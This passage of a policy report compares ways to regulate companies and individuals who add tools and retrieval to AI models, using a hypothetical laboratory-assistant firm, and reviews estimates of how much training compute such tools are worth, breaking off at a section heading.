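Lawmakers can regulate tools added after training without redefining the word "model." *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the term to the trained parameters and their architecture. Under that definition, a law meant to cover tools should do so explicitly. Deciding what should trigger the duties is harder. The trigger could be a risky modification, the act of running a model, or the size of the company.

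### Duties on companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else developed. Adding a scaffold counts, so a company that connects a model to tools can be a downstream developer without changing the model's parameters.

Williams and colleagues are cautious about regulating downstream developers directly. They would start with voluntary guidance to keep the model's documentation up to date, report incidents, and assess any change the developer suspects has increased the risk. They also think governments that regulate the original, or "upstream", developers should require them to prepare for modifications. An upstream developer might have to test likely modifications, warn customers about unsafe ones, and check who its customers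 are before allowing major changes. Downstream developers would get duties of their own only if these measures proved inadequate, for example if modified models kept causing harm.

In 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modifying models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable if the likely harms are small and frequent, but much less reasonable if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe. Simply requiring modifiers to register would let regulators know who was modifying what before anything went wrong.

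Under their sketch of direct regulation, a downstream developer has duties only if the original model is already regulated. It must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have another reason to believe that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement on tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. The developer would then have to register and show that the risk is acceptable, if necessary because of safeguards it has added.

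Connecting a tool to a model uses no training compute, so improvement on high-risk tasks is the indicator most likely to detect the change. But the test's first question excludes every model that the law doesn't already regulate. Williams and colleagues intend this, because they want to reinforce existing rules without extending them to more models. They accept that a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably risky if somebody enhanced it enough. Their test could catch a dangerous tool added to a regulated model, but it would miss an unregulated model that became dangerous through added tools, which is the case that most worries critics of compute thresholds.

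### Duties on companies that run models

Another option is to regulate whoever runs the models. This includes deployers, the AI Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, and the cloud and platform companies that provide the computing. The rules could apply to anyone who hosts a model for other people or uses one in a sensitive setting, regardless of the model's training compute.

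Ansari sorts the controls these companies could apply into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring produces records, such as how much computing each request used and which account sent it. Verification helps outsiders decide whether to trust a company's claims about its system. For example, a retrieval log lists the documents the model received, so an auditor can compare them with its answer. But today's logs are not tamper-proof, and the model itself writes the citations.

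Enforcement limits what a system can do. A provider can license access only to approved customers, or it can use tool authorisation, in which software checks each action the model attempts against a list of permitted ones. A model might be allowed to search a chemical database, for instance, but not to place an order. Tool authorisation is particularly relevant here because it applies when the model tries to act on its abilities.

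Cloud companies are an attractive target for regulation because there are few large ones and they already know who pays them. Ansari discusses proposals to make them check their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These proposals mostly concern training, where a large customer rents computing for a long time. Running models involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of them automated, so the few that matter are much harder to pick out.

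### Duties on large AI companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies at the frontier of AI development instead of particular models or uses. Its sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Anthropic's 2026 framework uses the same amount in one of its financial tests.

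Like Hooker, they think risk often comes from whole systems. They ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also describe a company that has a powerful agent with no sensitive biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is especially dangerous alone.

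Under one version of their proposal, a covered company would regularly disclose major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between these reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, such as building an existing model into a new system. A large developer that connected an old model to laboratory software therefore couldn't avoid reporting it by saying that the model hadn't changed, which is a clear advantage over a rule that applies only to new model releases.

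A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

The bigger weakness is that the proposal doesn't cover dangerous systems from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they say they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar concern that California's and New York's focus on large developers may leave out highly capable agents from smaller organisations.

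### A small firm with a laboratory assistant

Suppose a firm with 12 employees downloads an openly released model that another company trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm connects the model to 50,000 specialist papers on virus biology and to software that plans experiments and controls laboratory robots. It runs the product on rented cloud computers and sells vaccine laboratories access to it.

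With tools and retrieval, a model that would otherwise give general and sometimes outdated advice can look up a method, plan an experiment, read the results and adjust the next attempt. This could speed up vaccine research, but it could also help somebody trying to make a virus more dangerous.

The firm spends $3 million a year on AI research. The three approaches would treat it very differently:

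| Approach | Does the trigger apply? | What the firm would owe | What others would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies that modify models | No, if only models above 10^25 FLOP are regulated | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duties on companies that run models | Yes, if laboratory work counts as a sensitive setting | Customer checks, logs and limits on the tools | The cloud company would identify the firm, and the laboratories would supervise the product's use |
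| Duties on large AI companies | No, the firm spends about 0.3% of the $1 billion trigger | Nothing | The original developer would report on its own models and systems, if it is large enough |

If the original model had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the approach of Williams and colleagues could apply. The firm hasn't altered any safeguards, but a large improvement on virology tasks might give it reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and make its case to the regulator, probably by testing the model with and without the documents and software.

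The firm is in a reasonable position to run those tests. It knows its tools and customers. It also has the model's parameters, which give it more access than a company that uses a model through another company's service. But it may not know what dangerous material the original developer removed from the training data, or which risks that developer has already tested. A 12-person software firm may also employ nobody who can recognise a dangerous answer about viruses.

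Other companies have some of the missing knowledge. The original developer may employ biosecurity experts, but it probably doesn't know that the firm exists. The cloud company knows who is renting its computers and for how long, but it may not see which documents or tools the model uses. It would know more if it hosted the model itself, because the firm's requests would pass through its service. The laboratories know which experiments they run but can't easily judge the model's safeguards.

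The company that makes the laboratory software may be best placed to block a dangerous instruction before it reaches a robot. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that suppliers of tools usually count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, so the Act governs them mainly through contracts. They call this a "many-hands problem", because control and knowledge are divided among companies and none sees the whole risk.

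The Digital Omnibus deals with a small part of this problem. If a company changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, the original provider must share documentation, disclose known failures and give targeted technical access. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. The rule probably wouldn't help the small firm, because the firm starts with a model rather than a finished system, and a general research assistant is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act.

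### One person with a private computer

Suppose one person downloads the same model, gathers the papers and connects some laboratory software at home. No cloud company hosts the model, no customer signs a contract, and no company comes close to the $1 billion trigger. A law could still require the person to register, since the definition used by Williams and colleagues includes individuals. But a regulator probably wouldn't find out if the person failed to register, and somebody planning an attack would presumably ignore the requirement.

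For open models on private machines, Ansari suggests that governments would have to fall back on controlling chips. That might work for models that need specialised hardware, but is less promising for models that run on an ordinary computer.

The original developer can act most effectively before it releases the parameters, because many of the upstream duties that Williams and colleagues discuss would be impractical afterwards. Governments can still prosecute people who use the model to cause harm, and the owners of the papers and laboratory equipment can restrict access to them. These restrictions are most useful if the danger depends on something scarce. They do little if the papers are public and the only other tool is free software, which may well be the case for a cyberattack.

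Ball and Ramakrishnan mention strict rules on the use and possession of sufficiently powerful models as a last resort. They worry that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who assembled the tools.

### Objections to regulating many more companies

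Far more companies adapt models than train large ones. According to Williams and colleagues, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. If 1% of those 18,000 had to show that their systems were safe, a regulator would have 180 cases to assess, compared with the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs of the EU chapter had in mind.

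Regulators would also lose an advantage that Caputo (2025) describes: large pretraining runs need resources that governments can track, and only a few big companies can afford them.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, whose work covered much more than safety. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its senior technical roles paid $52,000 to $109,000, while technical roles at METR paid $200,000 to $340,000. Without more experts, the office would struggle to check 180 safety cases properly. Regulators could reduce the load by asking most companies only to register and reserving full assessments for those whose tools raise a specific concern. But this would work only if regulators asked the right questions on the registration form and companies described their tools honestly.

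Upstream and downstream developers also can't see enough of each other's work. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already provide under the AI Act, perhaps in the AI Office. That would help a regulator notice, for example, that several firms had connected the same model to similar laboratory software. The regulator still wouldn't learn about a firm that had never reported anything.

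Better visibility reduces privacy. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much monitoring existing privacy laws allow. In the laboratory example, a retrieval log could reveal a customer's unpublished research. A regulator could require the firm to keep the logs itself and hand over specific records only after an incident. This would protect customers better but make the logs much less useful for preventing harm.

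The remaining objection is that most tools are harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a company could have needed an assessment just for using a language model to help write a job advert. Duties on upstream developers can cause a similar problem, because a developer responsible for every modification may prohibit useful ones.

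These are good reasons to avoid a rule that covers everyone who connects a model to a tool, but they are weaker objections to a rule about particular combinations, such as a general-purpose model that can control laboratory equipment capable of handling dangerous viruses. Under the narrower rule, a law firm that connects the same model to its own contracts would have no new duties. The regulator would have to keep the list of combinations up to date and would inevitably miss some. Even so, the rule could cover the small firm at 3 × 10^24 FLOP without requiring thousands of harmless businesses to prove they are safe.

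## How much training compute the early tool gains were worth

How strict these rules should be depends partly on how much capability tools add. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues published the first broad estimate of this in terms of training compute. They worked only from published results, which covered more than a dozen techniques for improving a trained model, including three that gave it tools. For each technique, they worked out how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

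These estimates are now mostly of historical interest, since none of the models given the three tools was larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. But people still cite them in policy debates. Heim and Koessler cite a range of 5 to 20, the same range that appears in the summary Davidson and colleagues published with Epoch AI.

### How to calculate the gain

The compute-equivalent gain is a ratio between two amounts of training compute. Calculating it takes four steps:

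1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p\*, of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 40% on a maths test, or 55% with a calculator. If models without calculators reach 55% at 8 × 10^22 FLOP, the calculator's gain on that test is equivalent to using 8 times as much training compute.

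The definition assumes that every model is compute-optimal, meaning that its developer balanced parameters and training data so that no training run using less compute would have reached the same score. Otherwise C′ might be large only because a developer wasted compute.

The third step is the hard one, because developers train models at only a few sizes. Suppose the small model scores 55% with a calculator, and the only larger model tested used 20 times the compute and scored 50% without one. If scores rise with compute, reaching 55% without a calculator would take more than 20 times the compute, so the gain is more than 20, but it could be 25 or 200. Most of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues are lower bounds of this kind. If the larger model did slightly better than the small enhanced one, they used the ratio of the two models' compute as a rough estimate. If they had results for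 at least three sizes of ordinary model, and the scores followed a simple curve, they could read C′ off the curve.

They usually kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark. This makes sense if the ratios are true lower bounds, since the highest is the most informative. But it also favours comparisons where the larger model did badly for unrelated reasons.

### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. Software ran each call and kept it only if the result made the next few words sufficiently easier to predict. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the text with the useful calls left in.

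Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute for this further training with the usual formula:

2,000 steps × 128 sequences × 1,024 tokens × 6 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

That is about what a single A100 chip can compute in a day at 40% of its rated speed. GPT-J's original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the extra training added roughly 0.1%. The figure excludes the compute used to generate and check the candidate calls, which the EU's rule on synthetic data would probably count. That compute could be substantial, since Schick and colleagues got only a few thousand useful calculator examples from more than a million documents.

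Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the gain on those tests is:

gain > (3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20

On general question answering, Toolformer did worse than GPT-3 but better than OPT-66B, a Meta model trained with about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The same division gives a compute gain of more than a factor of 7. The translation tool made no significant difference on a multilingual test, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

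The original results cast doubt on the larger figures. On one set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5%, GPT-3 scored 14.0% and Toolformer scored 40.4%. When the researchers blocked Toolformer from calling any tool, it still scored 14.8%. That is above GPT-3's score, so the lower-bound method would count the extra training alone as equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. The rise from 14.8% to 40.4% is better evidence of what the calculator added, but it compares Toolformer with itself and can't be converted into training compute without knowing how scores rise with scale.

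The factual results depend heavily on the question-answering tool, a language model called Atlas with its own retrieval system. Toolformer called it for 98.1% of the statements it had to complete. Nobody included Atlas's training compute in Toolformer's total, or the compute used to run Atlas in the compute per answer. On the general question-answering tests, Schick and colleagues switched Atlas off because it would have made the task trivial. Toolformer then relied mainly on a simple search engine, with one call per question, and scored lower than GPT-3.

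The method can easily credit a tool with an advantage it didn't provide, as the multilingual test shows. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages, which by a simple comparison would mean a gain of more than 20 from the translator. But GPT-J without any tools beat GPT-3 in all six, largely because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English as instructed. Davidson and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking how GPT-J did without tools. But the same problem affects the test of dates, where GPT-J scored 3.9% without tools and GPT-3 only 0.8%. Toolformer scored 27.3%, but the questions required knowing the current date, which no amount of training on old text could have supplied.

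### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained three sizes of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The models could search with Bing, follow links, scroll and save quotations, which they then used to write an answer. They learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took 10 to 25 million tokens of extra training. GPT-3's original training took 300 billion, so the addition was about 0.01%.

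Their first estimate for WebGPT compares more demonstrations with a bigger model. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. All the GPT-3 models saw the same number of tokens in their original training, so compute rises in proportion to size:

gain ≈ 175 billion / 13 billion ≈ 13

The trends that Nakano and colleagues report give a similar result. Each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 to a quality score, and each doubling of the parameters added about 0.09. Eight times as many demonstrations is three doublings, which would add about 0.39. The increase in parameters is about 3.7 doublings, which would add about 0.34. The two gains are close, and the trend for parameters was noisy.

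However, every model in this comparison already had the browser, so the figure of 13 estimates the value of more fine-tuning with a browser, not the value of having one. A regulator shouldn't use it for a tool that somebody connects to a model without fine-tuning the model to use it.

The second estimate, of more than 220 times, does compare models with and without the browser. It comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A WebGPT model with 760 million parameters gave more truthful answers than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took over 220 times as much compute to train.

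This model also wrote four answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best. Such best-of-n selection can make a large difference on its own. On another set of questions, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest WebGPT model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. The estimate therefore combines the effects of browsing, fine-tuning and selection.

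GPT-3's performance on TruthfulQA also didn't improve with size, since larger models learned the same misconceptions from their training text. So the figure of 220 mostly reflects which models OpenAI happened to have. If OpenAI had tested a GPT-3 model ten times larger and found no improvement, the gain would have been more than 2,200, although the browser would have been just as useful. The result is still good evidence that browsing can correct a fault that more training of the same kind doesn't.

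### RETRO

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a system that retrieves text throughout prediction. RETRO divides its input into chunks of 64 tokens, finds similar passages in a database, and uses them to predict the next chunk. The full database held about 1.75 trillion tokens.

Most of the RETRO models used retrieval from the start of their training. Davidson and colleagues were interested in a different experiment, in which the RETRO researchers added retrieval to a model that had already been trained without it. They froze the model's existing parameters and trained only the new parts that read the retrieved passages, using 3% as many text sequences as the original training.

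The results varied greatly with the text. On C4, a collection of web pages, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat an ordinary model listed at 1.5 billion, and a 425-million-parameter model beat one listed at 7.5 billion. The original training used the same number of tokens for each, so the gains are the ratios of the sizes, about 8 and 17. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it:

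gain > 7.5 billion / 172 million ≈ 43

Davidson and colleagues seem to have used the retrieval models' sizes for the ordinary models too. Borgeaud and colleagues list the two larger ordinary models at 1.3 billion and 7.0 billion parameters. Using those sizes lowers the three gains to about 7.6, 16 and 41.

A bigger problem with the Wikitext103 result is that the database contained some of the test text, even though Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles from their Wikipedia data and filtered out close copies elsewhere. In a separate experiment on Wikitext103, perplexity, which falls as predictions improve, was 23 without retrieval, 19 with retrieval from Wikipedia alone, and 3.9 with retrieval from the full database. The researchers attribute the drop from 19 to 3.9 partly to the overlap. Retrieval also helped on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database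 was complete, so copying doesn't explain all of the improvement.

On two other datasets, the gain was close to 1. In Curation Corpus, the model summarizes articles it is already given, so looking up other documents adds little. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, which also depends mainly on the passage.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding retrieval takes less than 3.3% of the original training compute and less than 10% extra compute per answer. Both estimates are based on the assumption that retrieval adds less than 10% to the model's parameters, which is true only of the largest model. It adds 30% to the smallest and 15% to the next, and all the large gains came from those two. Their extra training could have taken up to about 4% of the original training compute, and their answers about 30% and 15% more compute. These amounts are still small, but they exclude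 the search itself and the 93 terabytes needed to index the full database.

### Costs and gains compared

Tools were one of five kinds of enhancement in the 2023 study, along with prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and better fine-tuning data. The table gives the published estimates, without the corrections above.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training (share of original) | Running cost (multiple) |
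|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | About 1 to more than 20 | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, without answer selection | About 13 | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Adding RETRO retrieval | About 1 to 43 | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 |
| LATS agent scaffold | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
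| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |

On these figures, tools give gains similar to those of prompts and scaffolds while adding almost no compute at run time. That is plausible for a calculator but much less so for WebGPT, which could take up to 100 browsing actions before answering and had to read a new description of its situation at each step. The figure of 1 for running compute must leave out most of that reading. Best-of-four selection would at least quadruple the compute again.

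The estimates for scaffolds are less certain than those for tools. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed the training compute of either model, and the tenfold difference between them was an outside estimate. On the question-answering test where LATS beat ReAct by 39 points, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, LATS was worth a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain, because it extends a line through two data points far beyond both.

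### How well the estimates hold up

GPT-3 was badly undertrained for its size, so the Toolformer comparison probably overstates the gain. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. For GPT-3's compute, that is 1.1 trillion tokens and a model of about 47 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 300 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters. A better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute. If it had needed only 10^23 FLOP, for example, the lower bound on Toolformer's gain would fall from 20 to about 7.

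The paper discusses this problem mainly in relation to step-by-step reasoning. Its main estimate there used PaLM, a family of Google models whose largest member was undertrained. An appendix repeats the calculation with Anthropic models that were probably better balanced. The gain fell from more than 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the result meaningless. The new tests also involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the fall. Nobody ran an equivalent check on the tool estimates, but this one suggests that they could be several times too high.

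Toolformer and GPT-3 also came from different developers and had different training data. The WebGPT and RETRO comparisons are less affected by such differences because each uses models from one family.

The inventors of the tools chose most of the benchmarks. Someone who gives a model a calculator will naturally test it on arithmetic, and is more likely to publish a comparison with a much larger model if the small one scores higher. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both biases. They also relied on a single paper for each enhancement, so they couldn't tell whether a gain would appear on similar tests the inventors hadn't picked.

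Even when the estimated gain is accurate, it usually applies to a narrow set of tasks. A twentyfold increase in training compute would improve a model's arithmetic, translation, programming and understanding of instructions. A calculator that gives the same improvement in arithmetic does little for the other tasks. This matters for compute thresholds because they use training compute as a proxy for general capability. Toolformer was not generally as capable as GPT-3, as the question-answering results show, and GPT-3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

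Very large gains, such as those for TruthfulQA and Minerva, deserve particular suspicion. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on a hard maths test and estimated that fine-tuning and majority voting (giving the most common of many answers) were together worth a 1.2-million-fold increase in training compute. They considered some of these results implausible and concluded that the line probably didn't describe how scores rise with compute.

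Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns, so it is also a mistake to multiply the gains together. If a tool was equivalent to 20 times more training compute, a prompt to 9 times more and a scaffold to 10 times more, multiplying them would make a 10^22 FLOP model equivalent to one trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is hard to believe. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to measure the diminishing returns, but their figures for AlphaCode are consistent with them. Six successive techniques raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, but only three of them helped, and the other three each lowered the score slightly. Tools can also combine badly for practical reasons. Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as another's input, so it couldn't check the date and then ask who played for a football club on that date.

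The measure fails when a model without tools can't do the task at all, as with questions about yesterday's news. One agent in the study searched the web, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and synthesised chemicals. A model without tools can't do this, so C′ doesn't exist. The authors gave no estimate in such cases and suggested comparing one agent with another instead. This is reasonable, but their figures therefore leave out some of the capabilities that regulators worry about most.

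Finally, the gain may depend on the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues start from a small enhanced model and estimate how large an ordinary model would have to be to match it. They note that one could instead start from a large ordinary model and estimate how small an enhanced model could be and still match it. A regulator who wants to lower a threshold needs the second estimate, made at the level where models become dangerous. GPT-J was trained with nearly 700 times less compute than the EU's threshold, so Toolformer's result is weak evidence about gains at that level unless they stay roughly constant as models grow.

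The authors reply that individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate. They think further experiments could identify the most misleading cases, and that the overall pattern supports cheap gains worth one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help much with errors that mostly point the same way, such as those from undertrained comparison models and favourable benchmarks. On the other hand, many of the estimates are lower bounds, and the tools were primitive by today's standards. The evidence supports gains equivalent to around ten times the training compute on some suitable tasks, but not gains of ten times or more across tasks in general.

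### Later attempts

Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 estimates into a trend, so that people assessing the risk of an open-weight model could predict how much it would improve after release. They had to assume an "average task", which they admitted was poorly defined, and they concluded that there was not enough data. They recommended experiments on how enhancements combine and direct tests on dangerous capabilities, rather than further refinement of the measure.

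METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 avoids the problem of tasks that need tools, because even the simplest scaffold included some tools. GPT-4's success rate was 8 percentage points higher with the most elaborate scaffold than with the simplest. When both models used the most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 scored roughly 26 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This gain can be roughly converted into training compute. If GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that difference added 26 points, then 8 points corresponds to a factor of 10^(8/26), or about 2. Given the margin of error, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to about 4. A factor of 2 is well below most of the 2023 estimates, but it measures the benefit of better tools over basic ones rather than of tools over none. The calculation also depends on an outside guess about OpenAI's training compute and attributes the whole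 difference between the two models to compute.

More recent work has mostly stopped converting gains into training compute. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models with different scaffolds and records both accuracy and price. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They compare this to about two years of falling prices for AI models. After they allowed for price and benchmark, scaffold choice explained more of the variation in scores than model choice.

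A hundredfold saving on running costs doesn't show how much extra training would have had the same effect, so it can't be treated as a compute-equivalent gain of 100. The general scaffold also had tools already, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of having any tools. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some of the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching scaffolds made some models do better and others worse.

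Two other comparisons found smaller differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds and found that the extra structure in the two more elaborate ones often brought no matching improvement in accuracy. Claude Opus got its best result on the easiest questions, 83%, with the simplest scaffold, although that scaffold generally used more tool calls. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial scaffolds with METR's own defaults, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and neither seemed to do better. Replacing a good scaffold therefore doesn't always improve results much, but these comparisons don't show how much worse the models would do without tools.

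Davidson and colleagues asked for controlled experiments in which researchers would train compute-optimal models from one family and test them with and without an enhancement on benchmarks chosen in advance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar experiment on improvements in training methods. Epoch AI trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without each improvement and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error without the improvement. An equivalent experiment for tools would be more expensive because it would need models large enough to use them.

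Of the three early tool studies, RETRO came closest to this design because it compared matched models at four sizes. Borgeaud and colleagues found that the gain on web text was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in parameters. This is probably the most reliable of the early figures, although it applies only to predicting text and some of the test pages overlapped with the database.

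## Whether small models gain as much from tools as large ones

The 2023 estimates mostly cover how much small models gained from tools. A compute threshold sorts models by size, so it also matters whether larger models gain as much. If small models gain far more, a model below the threshold could match one above it even when both have the same tools.

### When tools upset the ranking

Take one model trained with 10^24 FLOP and another trained with 10^25. The table multiplies each model's training compute by its gain from tools:

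| Gain of the 10^24 model | Gain of the 10^25 model | Equivalent compute with tools | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 | The tenfold gap stays the same |
| 20-fold | 2-fold | 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 | The gap disappears |
| 2-fold | 20-fold | 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 | The gap grows to a hundredfold |

In the second case, training compute no longer indicates which model is more capable. In the third, it distinguishes the two models better than it did without tools.

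The smaller model catches up only if:

small model's gain / large model's gain ≥ large model's compute / small model's compute

This condition is hard to meet when two models' training compute differs by a factor of 10. If the gain from tools fell from 6-fold for the smaller model to 3-fold for the larger one, the gap would narrow but the order would stay the same. Models with similar training compute can swap places much more easily, so tools are most likely to change the ranking among models close to a threshold.

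### Retrieval tested at five model sizes

The most direct measurement comes from Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models with 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, using about 20 training tokens per parameter, and then let each model look things up in the training data.

The store held about 1.2 trillion tokens. Most were general web text, and the rest included Wikipedia, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and mathematical pages. For each question, a small embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, found the 100 closest documents. A second small model, the reranker, then put the most relevant ones first.

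Processing the store means running a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model over 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token. That is a quarter of the smallest model's training compute, but only 0.2% of the largest's.

Fang and colleagues measured the gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the models without retrieval, where C is training compute:

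accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × log10(C / (2.48 × 10^22))))

The curve starts at 25%, the score from guessing, and levels off at 94%, the assumed highest achievable score. The largest model scored 76.3% alone and 81.9% with retrieval. The curve reaches 81.9% at 2.11 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the model's actual training compute, 7.34 × 10^23 FLOP, gives a multiplier of 2.9.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Score alone | Score with retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores read off the curve |
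|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The published multipliers average 4.9. They rise at first and then fall. Fang and colleagues take the initial rise as a sign that retrieval benefits from a better base model.

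The last column suggests a different pattern, in which the multiplier falls quickly at first and then settles at around 4, with no early rise. The patterns differ because the curve doesn't pass exactly through the five base scores. It places the 12.6-billion-parameter model's score without retrieval at 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well above the 1.9 × 10^22 that training took, so part of that model's 7.2-fold gain comes from this mismatch rather than from retrieval. Reading both scores off the curve removes the error.

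Retrieval narrows the gaps between models on either calculation, but doesn't change their order. Each model with retrieval outperforms the next larger model without it, but still falls behind when the larger model also has retrieval.

The largest of these models was trained with about one-fourteenth of the compute at the EU's threshold. If the published multipliers kept falling at the same rate, the multiplier would be about 2.7 for a 10^24 FLOP model and about 1.5 for a 10^25 FLOP model, which would shrink the tenfold gap between them to less than sixfold. If the multiplier stayed at 4, the gap would remain tenfold. The evidence for the largest model is limited, because a model without retrieval would need more compute than any of the five used to match it with retrieval, so its multiplier depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

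The gain also varies by subject. Averaged over the five models, retrieval was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 6.2 in science and mathematics, 3.5 in social sciences, 2.5 in humanities and 9.3 in a mixed category that includes medicine and business. At the largest size, these figures fell to 3.5, 2.2, 1.6 and 6.5, respectively.

Retrieval helped with science and mathematics more than one might expect, given that these subjects call for more reasoning. Fang and colleagues suggest that knowledge in these subjects may be harder to absorb in training, and that reading relevant text may help a model work through a problem as well as recall facts.

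### The elevenfold gain for Llama 3.1 8B

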